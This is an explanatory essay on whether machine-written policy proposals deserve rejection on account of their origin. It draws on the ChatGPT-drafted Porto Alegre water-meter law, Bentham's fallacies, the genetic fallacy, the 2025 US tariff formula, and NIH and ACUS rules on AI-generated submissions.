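# Should a policy proposal be rejected because a machine wrote it?

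## The question and an example to work through

Legislators and government departments now use AI systems to draft laws, regulations and policy proposals. According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law*, the first enacted law known to have been written by one is an ordinance about water meters in Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a one-sentence request for a bill to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. The council passed the bill unanimously in October and the mayor signed it on 23 November. Six days later Rosário announced that ChatGPT had written it.

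He deliberately didn't tell his colleagues that a machine had written the bill. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports his explanation that the bill would never have reached a vote if he had told them, and that risking its defeat over who wrote it would have been unfair to residents. Some colleagues felt duped. João Bosco Vaz, a councillor from another party, wanted the law revoked. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first spoke of a "dangerous precedent" but changed his mind within days, after reading about the subject and concluding that more such laws were coming.

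So what, if anything, should the council have done differently had it known?

The words on the page would have been the same either way, and the council did review them. Its drafting staff revised the bill in June, its chief lawyer gave an opinion in July, and its justice committee cleared it 7–0 in August, with Rosário casting one of the seven votes. But the lawyer and the committee considered only whether the bill was lawful, and left its merits to the members. That left the members to judge a clause that gives the water department 30 days to replace a stolen meter. If the department misses the deadline, the customer pays no water charges for the unmetered period. Rosário hadn't asked for that. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" he said of the chatbot, in To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. He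 also said that he had asked the water department for help with the bill and never heard back.

A member who asked "why thirty days and not sixty?" would therefore have found that the bill's sponsor had no answer. Anyone could have asked that without knowing that ChatGPT wrote the bill, but knowing would have made the question much more obvious. Sponsors of ordinary bills can also lack an answer. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) quotes an interview in which Rosário pointed out that councillors often copy the wording of a similar law from another city. In that case, though, somebody can call the other city and ask how its deadline worked out.

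### Who wrote the water-meter law?

Press accounts mostly credit the whole law to ChatGPT. This is roughly right about the wording but rather misleading about the policy, because of how such a draft is produced.

Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on a very large amount of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Further training on examples and human ratings makes the model follow instructions. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the draft is complete. The model can look up a statute only if the developers have attached a search tool, and the default version of GPT-3.5, which Rosário used, had none.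 He described it as drawing on a database of laws, which is how it looks from the outside. The draft ends with a clause bringing the law into force on publication because Brazilian laws so often end that way. It probably sets a thirty-day deadline because that deadline is also very common.

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that models which only predict a sensible next word cannot supply the judgement a good law needs. Next-word prediction is a fair description of how a model produces text, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. The quality of the predictions depends on what the model learned in training and what material its users give it, and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the systems in use in 2026. Whether a particular draft suits a particular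 city depends on what the draft says and on the city's circumstances.

The person at the keyboard matters as well. Porto Alegre City Council has published Rosário's request, ChatGPT's eight articles and the drafting staff's revision of them, so for once it is possible to trace a law piece by piece:

| Part of the law | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| No charge to the customer for replacing a stolen meter | Rosário's request |
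| Customer must report the theft at once | ChatGPT |
| 30 days to replace the meter; no water charges for the unmetered period if the department misses the deadline | ChatGPT |
| Department may still charge a customer whose negligence allowed the theft | ChatGPT |
| Form: a new article inside an existing law of 1987 | Drafting staff |
| "User of the service" in place of "property owner" | Drafting staff |
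| Power for the department to issue further rules | ChatGPT wrote it; drafting staff cut it |

The City of Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023), as the mayor signed it, follows the staff's revision. To Vima is therefore wrong that the bill went to the vote exactly as ChatGPT had written it, although Rosário does seem to have submitted the draft unchanged. The staff's changes were small, and The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, which relays a Washington Post report, calls them minimal. Still, replacing "owner" with "user" looks like a change of substance, since it plausibly brings in tenants who pay their own water bills.

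Rosário also chose to keep what he was given, which the table doesn't show. He liked the idea of waiving the water bill and left it in, "even though it wasn't mine". Another councillor might have struck the clause, or asked for five drafts and taken the third. A person can shape a text a great deal through what they request, select and edit, so its origin is a matter of degree, even if the final wording shows no trace of their influence.

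A *policy package* is a set of measures that someone proposes together, for adoption as a whole or in part. A proposal is *machine-generated* if a computer system produced most of it, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. The Porto Alegre bill is machine-generated in this sense, even though its central idea came from Rosário. A bill by Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, probably isn't. McQue reports that Priestley used language models to compare how different states protect the data they hold. She found a Californian law this way, discussed it with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and then based her bill on it. Many proposals will fall between these two, and a reviewer will learn very little about them from a yes-or-no label. *Provenance* is a fuller account of how a proposal came about, covering who or what wrote it, from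 which material and on whose instructions. *Source neutrality* is the rule that reviewers should judge a proposal on its content and evidence, whoever or whatever proposed it.

### Three questions inside the word "reject"

When someone says that a council should reject a proposal because a machine wrote it, they could be answering any of three questions.

- **Are its claims true?** A package comes with statements about how things stand and about what the measures will do.
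- **Is it wise to adopt it?** This takes in costs, alternatives, risks and what the community cares about.
- **Does its author have any standing to propose it, or to decide on it?** Standing is about who may take part in making rules for other people, however good the rules are.

The answers can differ, as they did in Porto Alegre. ChatGPT wrote in its justification for the bill that the water department was responsible for the security of the meters, and the drafting staff left the justification unchanged. The council's chief lawyer disagreed in his preliminary legal opinion on the bill, Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023). He wrote that responsibility normally lies with the customer, who has a duty to look after the equipment, and cited three court decisions to that effect. So one of the main premises of the justification was, at best, badly misleading about the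 existing law. But the lawyer added that nothing prevented the council from moving the responsibility to the city by law, so the bill could still be a good idea despite the bad argument for it. A proposal can also be factually correct and still be a poor use of public money.

As a councillor, Rosário was formally entitled to introduce the bill. The justice committee confirmed in its report, Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer CCJ* (2023), that any councillor may introduce a bill of this type. ChatGPT neither introduced the bill nor voted on it. The committee had no occasion to ask whether that settles the matter, or whether something goes wrong when elected members give their names and votes to a text that none of them wrote.

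The local critics were not all answering the same question either. Vaz complained that Rosário should have talked to the other councillors first, an objection to a colleague's conduct that would stand even if the law were excellent. Sossmeier's initial worry, as Global Voices reports it, was that more complex laws with other kinds of impact might follow. He was questioning whether using AI this way is wise, and his concern was more about future bills than this one. Neither man seems to have claimed that the water-meter law was bad.

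### Two positions

One position is that reviewers should judge only a proposal's content, because a law acts on people through its words. If two councils adopt the same text, one from a chatbot and one from a committee of lawyers, residents in both cities get the same meters on the same terms. Any flaw can be found in the text or its evidence, and a reviewer who finds none but votes no on learning who wrote it makes residents worse off because of a fact that doesn't affect them. Legislatures don't apply such a test to human drafters. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that twenty-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, and that AI might improve on some of them. Human drafters also make mistakes. Schneier on Security recalls the typo that nearly brought down the US health-care reform before the Supreme Court excused it in 2015. The position has a long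 history. Jeremy Bentham listed attacking a measure through its proposer among the fallacies of politics, and logicians call it a genetic fallacy to treat a claim's origin as settling its truth when the origin has no bearing on it.

One option is to *treat the origin as a reason in itself* to reject the proposal. Council members approve most of what they vote on without checking it closely, because they assume that somebody has talked to the people affected, thought about the unusual cases, and will have to face the voters if it goes wrong. A machine-generated text can read just as well when none of that is true. Rosário says he would normally have spent days with his team and legal sources, but the draft took about fifteen seconds. According to Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer whom McQue interviewed, questioning the system afterwards doesn't make up for this, because its answers cannot explain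 why it produced those words. Somebody may also have shaped the text on purpose. Schneier on Security expresses less concern about AI mistakes than about powerful people using AI to insert loopholes too subtle for a human reader to notice. The objection also rests on a belief that people have a claim to live under rules made by other people who answer to them, which better drafting wouldn't address.

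In much of this second case, the machine origin is evidence of which steps somebody probably skipped and whose interests the text might serve. A defender of source neutrality can accept much of this and reply that reviewers should check for those problems. Only the last sentence of the case makes the origin matter even after the checks find nothing wrong.

Some people also want a proposal's origin disclosed without wanting the proposal rejected. Schneier on Security approves of the help Rosário got but holds that he should have told the Porto Alegre council before it voted. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who used ChatGPT to help write a bill, told Jeantet and Savarese that he is in favour of the practice "as long as it's clear". Rosário defends his silence by saying that his colleagues would have killed the bill if they had known who wrote it. He may be right, but nobody can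 now test that on this bill.

### An invented city

A stolen water meter is too small a matter to carry the whole argument, so take an invented case with more at stake. A city's transport department commissions an AI system to work out how to reduce congestion. Officials set the goal and supply traffic counts and household data, and the system returns a package of four measures with a supporting report:

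- a charge for driving into the centre at peak hours;
- new bus lanes on the main roads into the centre;
- a parking reform that raises the price of street parking in the centre;
- a rebate on the road charge for low-income drivers.

The officials tidy the wording and send the package to the city council, which may adopt all, some or none of it. Several councillors want to reject it because a machine wrote it. Others reply that only the content matters.

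Most of the case depends on a two-part claim in the supporting report: *the package will cut peak traffic by at least 10% within two years without leaving low-income households worse off.* Both parts have to be true. For the first, suppose that 40,000 vehicles now enter the centre during the peak on an average weekday. Within two years, the package has to bring that figure down to 36,000 or lower, so a fall caused by a recession doesn't count. The second part needs clearer wording before anyone can test it. If it means that no low-income household loses out, it is almost certainly false, because some driver will miss the deadline for the rebate. A more useful reading is that low-income households as a group are no worse off on average, after counting the road charge, parking, the rebate and travel time. That average should include households without a car, which get nothing from the rebate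 but might benefit considerably from faster buses.

Even if the claim is true, the council still has to decide whether a 10% cut is worth the money and the disruption, and whether another plan would justify them better. It must also decide what part, if any, a commissioned system should play in a choice that only the council has the authority to make. The claim covers the four measures together. If the council adopts the road charge but drops the rebate, it may well get its 10% cut, but the forecast for low-income households does not cover that version.

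## Sorting the objection: when origin is evidence and when it is not

A councillor who votes against the congestion package because a machine wrote it is judging a measure by its proposer. In 1809, according to Singer (2015), Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, began collecting arguments of this kind from parliamentary debates. He wanted to expose the bad arguments politicians were using to block reforms such as the abolition of "rotten boroughs", seats with so few voters that a powerful lord could in effect choose the member of parliament. Much of what he wrote applies to machines with little change.

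### Bentham on attacking and praising the proposer

In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), Bentham sorts attacks on a proposer into six kinds: that he has a bad design, that he has a bad character, that he has a bad motive, that he has contradicted himself, that he keeps suspicious company, and that he shares a name with people who once did harm. Bentham thinks these allegations get weaker down the list, because each later one serves mainly as evidence for an earlier one.

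Bentham finds the same faults in all of them. The proposer's character is irrelevant to what the measure will do. The attack also works about as well against the best imaginable measure as against the worst, so it doesn't help a legislator tell good measures from bad ones. The House of Commons had 658 members at the time, and Bentham points out that any group that large contains people of every character, so good measures will have some bad supporters.

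Bentham also suggests that people who attack a measure's proposer must privately think the measure good, since otherwise they would show what is wrong with it. This argument is poor by his own standards, because it judges a measure by the supposed state of mind of its opponents. Opponents may instead attack the proposer because they lack the time or training to examine the measure.

His argument about control is much better. A legislator who rejects whatever a bad man supports gives that man power over his vote. The bad man can defeat a good measure by praising it and get a harmful one passed by denouncing it. Bentham writes, "You miss the harbour, because he has steered into it." The same trick would work on a council that rejected every idea a machine had proposed. A resident who hates bus lanes could ask a chatbot for a plan full of them and submit it before the transport department finished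 its own. If the council's rule covered only machine-written wording, the trick would fail, but an official could then resubmit the four measures in her own words, and the city would get the same policy.

Praise misleads in a similar way. Bentham's example is ministers whose friends opposed a reform because, they said, men of such integrity didn't need it. He replies that the merits of the measure are better evidence about the ministers than their reputation is about the measure, and that accepting the argument once would give whoever holds office a veto over everything. A company selling a policy system might advertise that the system has no party, no career and no friends to reward. Even if that is true, the package it proposes could still leave low-income households worse off.

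Bentham doesn't dismiss the charge of bad design outright. The accuser typically isn't claiming that the measure at hand is harmful, only that it prepares the way for another one that is. (If he does claim that the measure at hand is harmful, for example because it contains a hidden loophole, he is arguing about the measure and Bentham has no complaint.) The accuser then has four things to prove:

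1. The proposer really intends to bring forward the later measure.
2. The later measure will go through.
3. It will turn out to be a bad one.
4. It would not go through without the present measure.

Suppose that the company behind the city's AI system also sells traffic cameras, and a councillor suspects that the peak-hour charge is a first step towards charging drivers all day. The fourth point is easy to forget here. If all-day charging is coming anyway, rejecting the package deprives the city of faster buses and prevents nothing. Bentham adds that the accusation insults the legislators who hear it, since it presumes that they'll be too foolish or too weak to vote the later measure down. This is slightly unfair, because once the cameras are up, extending the charge costs very little, and a sensible future council might do it for that reason. A councillor could, however, offer that kind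 of consideration as proof of the fourth point.

The allegation about a shared name fits AI best. Bentham's example is that opponents of relief for English Catholics cited persecutions by Catholics of much earlier generations. He allows the argument some weight where people who share a name also share an interest, but the name is only a sign, and people change. "AI" covers both the chatbot that drafted the Porto Alegre bill without looking anything up and a 2026 system that works through a city's own traffic counts. The chatbot's failings are evidence about the newer system only to the extent that the causes of those failings are still present in it.

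All this assumes that the legislator can examine the measure. Bentham concedes, in discussing both character and inconsistency, that a man's record can weaken the force of his opinion when he offers it as an authority. So a proposer's record becomes relevant when he asks people to take his word for something.

### The genetic fallacy and its exception

Logicians call the wider form of this mistake the genetic fallacy. An *ad hominem* argument ("against the person") attacks the person making a claim instead of the claim itself. The genetic fallacy also covers origins that aren't people, such as a dream or a computer. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) collects several textbook definitions. In Abraham Kaplan's version, the fallacy is judging an assertion by its source "rather than by the evidence or argument available for it".

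Wesley Salmon's version relies on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938. The *context of discovery* covers how a physicist comes to think of a theorem, and the *context of justification* covers how she shows that the facts support it. The fallacy, as Salmon describes it, is to treat something from the first context as if it belonged to the second. Ward cites Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted to rule out any difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science, so that nobody could count a physicist's being Jewish against his physics.

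But the two contexts can overlap. In an example that Ward borrows from Larry Wright, a clunking noise both causes a driver to believe that her car needs servicing and justifies that belief. Ward quotes Kevin Klement's remark that a belief's causal history is "sometimes relevant to its epistemic status", meaning to whether someone is justified in holding it. On the view that Ward describes, the history is relevant only when someone has shown independently that it bears on the justification. The noise counts as evidence because people know what worn parts sound like. Scalambrino (2018), in *Genetic Fallacy*, allows for such cases by defining the fallacy as drawing a conclusion based *solely* on origin.

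"A machine wrote it, therefore it is false" is a fallacy as it stands. It becomes an ordinary inductive argument with an added premise, such as "seven out of ten of this system's traffic reports have overstated the benefits, and this is one of its traffic reports." That premise may well be true, but someone has to check the system's past reports to find out. Even true premises would make the conclusion only probable, and further information, including what the report itself says, could strengthen or weaken the argument.

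### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

Probability theory gives a fairly precise answer to how much it helps to read the report. The answer appears in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on Read the Sequences by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI.

He starts with a listener called Arthur and four speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenage delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur puts Barry's claim at 90% and Charles's at 10%. David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics and argue for it, David well and Ernie badly, and Arthur again says 90% and 10%. So far authority and argument seem equally powerful. Then Barry and Charles present full technical cases that are equally good, and Arthur learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Barry's lead over Charles almost disappears,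 but David keeps nearly all his lead over Ernie.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a chain of causes:

truth → good arguments → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts base their beliefs on the arguments. If nothing else connects the truth of a claim to what experts believe, the result follows in three steps.

1. The truth can influence the expert only through the arguments. Among claims with equally good arguments, the expert is therefore as likely to believe a false one as a true one: P(expert | argument, truth) = P(expert | argument). The bar means "given".
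2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument) × P(expert | argument, truth) ÷ P(expert | argument).
3. By step 1, the last two terms are equal and cancel, which leaves P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Once someone knows the argument, hearing that the expert believes it no longer changes the probability that it is right. The argument *screens off* the expert. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate.

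Yudkowsky puts limits on this himself. Arthur has to understand the technical arguments, because otherwise they are "just impressive noises" and he is back to judging the speaker. A better authority is also more likely to know about counter-evidence, and hearing the evidence a speaker considered doesn't reveal what he missed. Some steps in an argument also require judgement that takes decades of experience to form. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the same statement about probability deserves more trust, though only slightly more, when it comes from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote about probability, than when it comes from Yudkowsky himself. He adds that he once found an error in one of Jaynes's books.

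Asking who *wrote* the argument adds a complication. Yudkowsky's expert comes at the end of the chain, after examining the arguments, but a drafter comes before them. The truth and the drafter both shape the argument, and two causes of the same thing behave differently from links in a chain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pair of dice. A six on one die gives no information about the other until someone announces that the total is seven. Similarly, a drafter's identity may reveal nothing about whether a congestion plan works until a persuasive report arrives. Then it matters a lot whether that drafter could have written an equally persuasive report for a useless plan, as some AI systems can.

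Yudkowsky's result still holds if a careful reader has confirmed that the premises are true, that they support the conclusion, and that nobody has withheld anything important. She then has nothing left to learn from the drafter's name. But any of these checks can fail, and origin is evidence when one does.

### Three conditions under which origin still informs

Origin still tells a reviewer something about whether a claim is true if at least one of these conditions holds:

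- the reviewer cannot check a step in the argument;
- the proposer chose which evidence to show;
- the text rests on testimony, so that the reviewer has to take somebody's word for a premise.

The first condition depends on the reader. A councillor may be unable to check a traffic model that the transport department's engineers could rerun in an afternoon. People can also be wrong about what they have checked. *Writing That is Language Now?* (sfeucht, 2025) describes a nonsensical machine-written paper submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Two reviewers scored it 8 out of 10, which helped put it in the top 17% of submissions, before a third flagged it and the organisers rejected it. The two reviewers presumably thought they had followed the argument. The third complained that the text looked sophisticated but had no real substance, a fault that anyone could in principle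 have found without knowing who wrote it. Still, although it is only one paper, it suggests that fluent writing can make people feel they have checked something when they haven't.

The slogan "the words are the same either way" goes wrong at the second condition. Suppose the city's report cites three studies in which packages like this one cut traffic. Suppose also that each study has a 70% chance of coming out favourable if the packages work and a 30% chance if they don't, independently of the others. If the drafter picked three studies before seeing their results, three favourable ones are nearly 13 times as likely if the packages work (0.7³ = 0.343) as if they don't (0.3³ = 0.027). Now suppose the drafter had ten studies and showed the council the best three. The chance that at least three of the ten were favourable is more than 99% if the packages work and about 62% if they don't, so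 three favourable studies are only about 1.6 times as likely if the packages work. The two reports could be identical word for word, but a reader who knows how the drafter chose the studies should be much more impressed by the first.

The third condition covers premises that reasoning alone can't confirm, because someone has to have counted the cars, visited the depot or asked the residents. A language model working from documents has done none of this, so any such premise it states is only as reliable as its source, and deserves very little trust without one.

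Here is how the test applies to some statements that might appear in the invented city's report:

| Statement | Can a councillor check it? | What origin adds |
|---|---|---|
| Going from 40,000 vehicles to 36,000 is a cut of 10% | Yes, by arithmetic | Nothing |
| The four measures will remove 4,500 vehicles from the morning peak | No, because it comes from a traffic model | The system's record on similar forecasts, until an engineer reruns the model |
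| Road charges cut traffic in three other cities | Yes for those three, but she can't see which cities the drafter passed over | How the system, and the officials who instructed it, chose the cities |
| The depot has room for the extra buses | Only by asking | Whether anyone at the depot said so |

The fact that a machine wrote the report matters little in any of these rows. For the traffic forecast, a councillor needs to know *which* system made it and how its earlier forecasts turned out, and a good record should raise her confidence. For the evidence from other cities, the transport officials may matter more than the machine. If they told the system to argue for a road charge, the choice of evidence is largely theirs, and the same instruction to a human consultant should cause the same worry. The traffic counts came from the department, so they are as reliable as the department's counters,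 whoever typed up the results.

A condition can also stop applying. When an independent engineer reruns the model and gets 4,500 vehicles, the councillor is relying on the engineer rather than the AI system for that number, which is usually an improvement. So instead of voting no, a suspicious councillor would do better to list the statements that meet one of the conditions and get someone to check them.

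The test applies only to claims that can be true or false, so it doesn't help us decide whether a 10% cut in traffic is worth the cost.

### Does anyone stand behind a machine-written text?

Some people think that the third condition rules out machine-written text. *Testimony* is a statement that someone accepts at least partly because they trust the person who makes it, and a council learns most of what it knows about its city from testimony. In the LessWrong forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argues that the output of a large language model (LLM) cannot serve as testimony.

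The post begins with two people who think in different ways but publish identical texts. TsviBT argues that the difference can matter even to a reader who sees only the text, because readers want more from a writer than the words. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, so others can learn whom to trust about what. They can also ask her what she meant, which alternatives she rejected and how sure she is, and they can trace a claim back to whoever first made it. In one of TsviBT's examples, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. David needs to know that Carol and Bob both relied on what Eve told them. TsviBT thinks that text from a language model gives him no way to find this out, because it consists of unsourced summaries of what people generally say.

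This fairly describes the thirty-day deadline in the Porto Alegre bill. The sponsor couldn't explain it, and nobody else had chosen it.

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) points out that people in many fields already treat AI outputs as testimony. They judge them true or false, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources. Petruzella is mainly concerned with the exception people make for what AI systems say about their own inner states, and asks whether these practices are consistent, not whether they are justified. This is a weak reply to TsviBT, because people also judge, correct and cite maps, which have no reputation at stake. The comparison with maps does show that a source can be useful without being a witness. A navigator trusts a chart because of how surveyors made it and how it has performed, and a council could trust a traffic model for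 similar reasons.

Philosophers have a parallel dispute over whether language models produce "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. In a talk, Wyatt sets out an influential Frankfurt-style account by Hicks and colleagues (2024) and an objection by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) that the account should look at the output. Wyatt sides with the objection and proposes to define LLM bullshit by the quality of what the models produce. His approach is more practical for a council reviewing a package, because councillors can test a forecast against traffic data but have no good way to test whether a language model cares about the truth. Indifference would still be worth knowing about if it predicted errors that a review would miss, so the condition about steps that nobody can check applies here too.

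A better reply to TsviBT is that a person can take a machine's text and vouch for it, as ministers do with speeches other people wrote. If the head of the transport department signs the report, answers questions about it and accepts the blame for its mistakes, the council has her testimony. TsviBT answers that if the text contains surprising claims she hasn't investigated, she shouldn't publish it, and if she has investigated them, she could write something better herself. The first point is right, and it applies directly to an official who signs a report she hasn't read. The second is reasonable advice for people writing essays on a forum, where readers come partly to see how somebody thinks, but it is much less convincing for a report on bus lanes. A department head who has checked every figure may still write worse than the machine, and the council wants the figures. TsviBT also accepts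 that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the text.

The argument also doesn't apply to large parts of a policy package. "The charge applies from seven to ten in the morning" is a rule, not an assertion about the world, so nobody needs to vouch for its truth. Councillors can judge it by working out what would happen if the city enforced it. They do need someone to vouch for the many assertions in the supporting report.

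### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly every country. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the government's trade-policy agency, explained the arithmetic behind the tariffs that night, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's 'Reciprocal' Tariff Formula Is All About Trade Deficits* (2025) reports. Within days, critics attacked both the policy's suspected origin and its content.

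USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* looks for the tariff that would bring the trade deficit with each country to zero. A tariff raises the price of imports, and people then buy fewer of them. Let φ (phi) be the share of the tariff that gets through to import prices, and ε (epsilon) the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%. To close the gap, imports have to fall by the difference between imports and exports, so:

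tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that these multiply to 1 and so make no difference to the answer, which is just the deficit divided by imports. WBHM's *How much will tariffs raise prices?* reports that China sold the United States $439 billion of goods a year and that the US deficit with China was $294 billion, and 294 ÷ 439 is 67%. The administration halved each result, rounded it and set a minimum of 10%, which gave China a tariff of 34%.

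Critics soon noticed that chatbots produce much the same formula. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) cites a test by The Verge, a technology news site, which asked several chatbots for an "easy" way to fix trade deficits and mostly got a version of the formula. The economist Paul Krugman made the same point in *Will Malignant Stupidity Kill the World Economy?* and compared USTR's note to the work of a student who hadn't done the reading.

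The resemblance is weak evidence that a chatbot was involved. The people running these tests asked for something simple, and dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest rule possible. One user's request, quoted in Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*, even specified the 10% minimum. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs?* adds that chatbots imitate what people often post online, so a hurried official and a chatbot could easily have reached the same idea independently. Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* concedes, despite its headline, that outsiders can't know whether a chatbot was used. According to The Dispatch, a White House spokesman denied only that the rates came from trade deficits, and he linked to the USTR statement, which opens by confirming that they did.

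On 4 April 2025, economists at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, published *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense*. The paper shows that USTR's value for φ is based on the wrong price. The formula needs the effect of a tariff on *import* prices, which American firms pay for foreign goods, and USTR itself defined φ that way. But USTR justified its figure of 0.25 by citing research by Alberto Cavallo and colleagues on *retail* prices, which rose much less. The same research found that tariffs pass almost fully into import prices, and AEI gives the correct value as 0.945.

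With that value, a given tariff cuts imports almost four times as much, so the tariff that closes the deficit is about a quarter as large. Lesotho's falls from 50% to 13.2% and Vietnam's from 46% to 12.2%. China's would be about 9%, which the minimum raises to 10%. Later evidence supports AEI here. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) estimate that a 10% tariff in 2025 raised prices at the border by about 9%.

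AEI's corrected table is still open to dispute because it keeps USTR's value of 4 for ε. USTR cites recent research that puts the long-run figure near 2, and says it chose the higher figure to be conservative. With 2 and 0.945, China's tariff comes out at about 18%, roughly half of what the president announced. AEI's economists also reject the whole approach, because the deficit with a particular country also depends on capital flows, supply chains and geography, so they consider closing it a poor measure of how fairly that country trades. The Dispatch reports the complaint that the calculation ignored services, in which the United States has a surplus of nearly $300 billion. WBHM finds the calculation very rough but its basic logic sound, since tariffs raise prices and higher prices reduce imports.

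These objections are all about the policy, and they would apply equally if a professor had worked out the formula by hand. Much of the rest of the debate was about the people behind the formula, a kind of argument Bentham would have recognised. Axios reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the formula by praising the government's "huge staffs of economists". According to Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula was rigged to get inflated rates* (2025), Derek Scissors, another economist at AEI, claimed that officials had rigged the numbers because the president wanted high tariffs. If he was right about the motive, that might explain why nobody corrected the 0.25, but it took a comparison with Cavallo's research to show that the number was wrong.

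The chatbot theory had a little value for someone who knew no economics and read about the tariffs on 3 April. That reader couldn't check the formula and might reasonably have given some weight to Lutnick's economists. A sign that they had borrowed the method from a chatbot would have been a reason to give them less. The theory could also have led a more expert reader to check the sources and find that USTR's note relies on Cavallo's research for φ but leaves it out of the list of references. By the next day, anyone could read AEI's explanation and compare USTR's definition of φ with the sentence that justifies its value. After that, proof that ChatGPT had or hadn't written the formula would have made almost no difference to the case against it.

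The title of Pursuit's *Is the US government handing its tariff decision making to AI?* (2025) raises a different question, about who is making the decisions. That question would be just as serious if the chatbot had got φ right.

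## First checks: whether to consider it, who answers for it, and whether its sources exist

Economists found the mistake in the tariff formula by reading USTR's note and looking up the research behind it. That takes time, and some public bodies would rather not spend any on machine-written text.

### Rules that turn on origin

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has a strict rule of this kind. In *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, NIH (2025) announced that it would no longer count a grant application as the applicant's original idea if AI had "substantially developed" all or any section of it. NIH expects applicants to propose original ideas, so the rule in effect excludes these applications. If officials detect AI use after awarding a grant, they may refer the scientist for a misconduct investigation and suspend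 or end the grant. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) still lets applicants use AI "in limited aspects to reduce administrative burden".

The same notice limits each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. The limit took effect on 25 September 2025. Ohio State University's *NIH policy update* says that applications from earlier that year didn't count towards it, so 2026 is the first full year under the limit.

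NIH gives three reasons for this. It wants to fund original ideas. It worries that AI use leads to plagiarism and fabricated citations. And it has evidence that AI tools let some investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which strains reviewers.

The first reason doesn't apply to a city council. Scientists compete for grants to pursue their own ideas, so it matters whose ideas they are. A bus lane doesn't need to be original, and copying a road charge that worked elsewhere is usually wiser than inventing one. The worry about fabricated citations does apply, but a reviewer can look citations up. The third reason is the most serious, and it concerns the number of proposals more than who wrote them.

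The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has dealt with a related problem. US agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule and consider the relevant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Communications Daily's *Panel Delays Recommending Agencies Limit Some Comments* (2021). Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* reports that broadband companies had paid for a campaign that collected people's details by promising rewards such as gift cards. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early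 language model, to send close to 1,000 comments to the website of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) is much milder than the NIH rule. It recommends that agencies flag or separately store comments they identify as computer-generated, and record that they have done so. An agency that relies on such a comment in its final rule should say so. That advice makes sense only if a machine-written comment can contain something worth relying on. ACUS expects these comments to be less informative than others, or at least informative in a different way. It also questions whether software's output qualifies under the law, which invites comments from "interested persons". It leaves open how much weight agencies should give computer-generated comments.

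A public comment can contain a fact or an argument, and it can also show that somebody holds a view. A fake comment is no evidence that anyone holds the view, but its argument may still be correct. The city's congestion package offers only facts and arguments, unless its supporting report claims that residents are in favour. So ACUS's approach of labelling the text and reading it anyway suits a policy package better than NIH's. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, does want agencies to have the power to ignore some submissions, but only those "shown to have been fraudulently transmitted by bots", and the reason for ignoring those is mainly the fraud.

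### Cheap drafts and expensive reviews

People who say that only content matters give the workload argument too little attention. A person with a chatbot can write a forty-page proposal over lunch, and a council's staff may need weeks to review it. When drafting was hard, the effort filtered out some proposals, because few people would spend a month on one they didn't take seriously.

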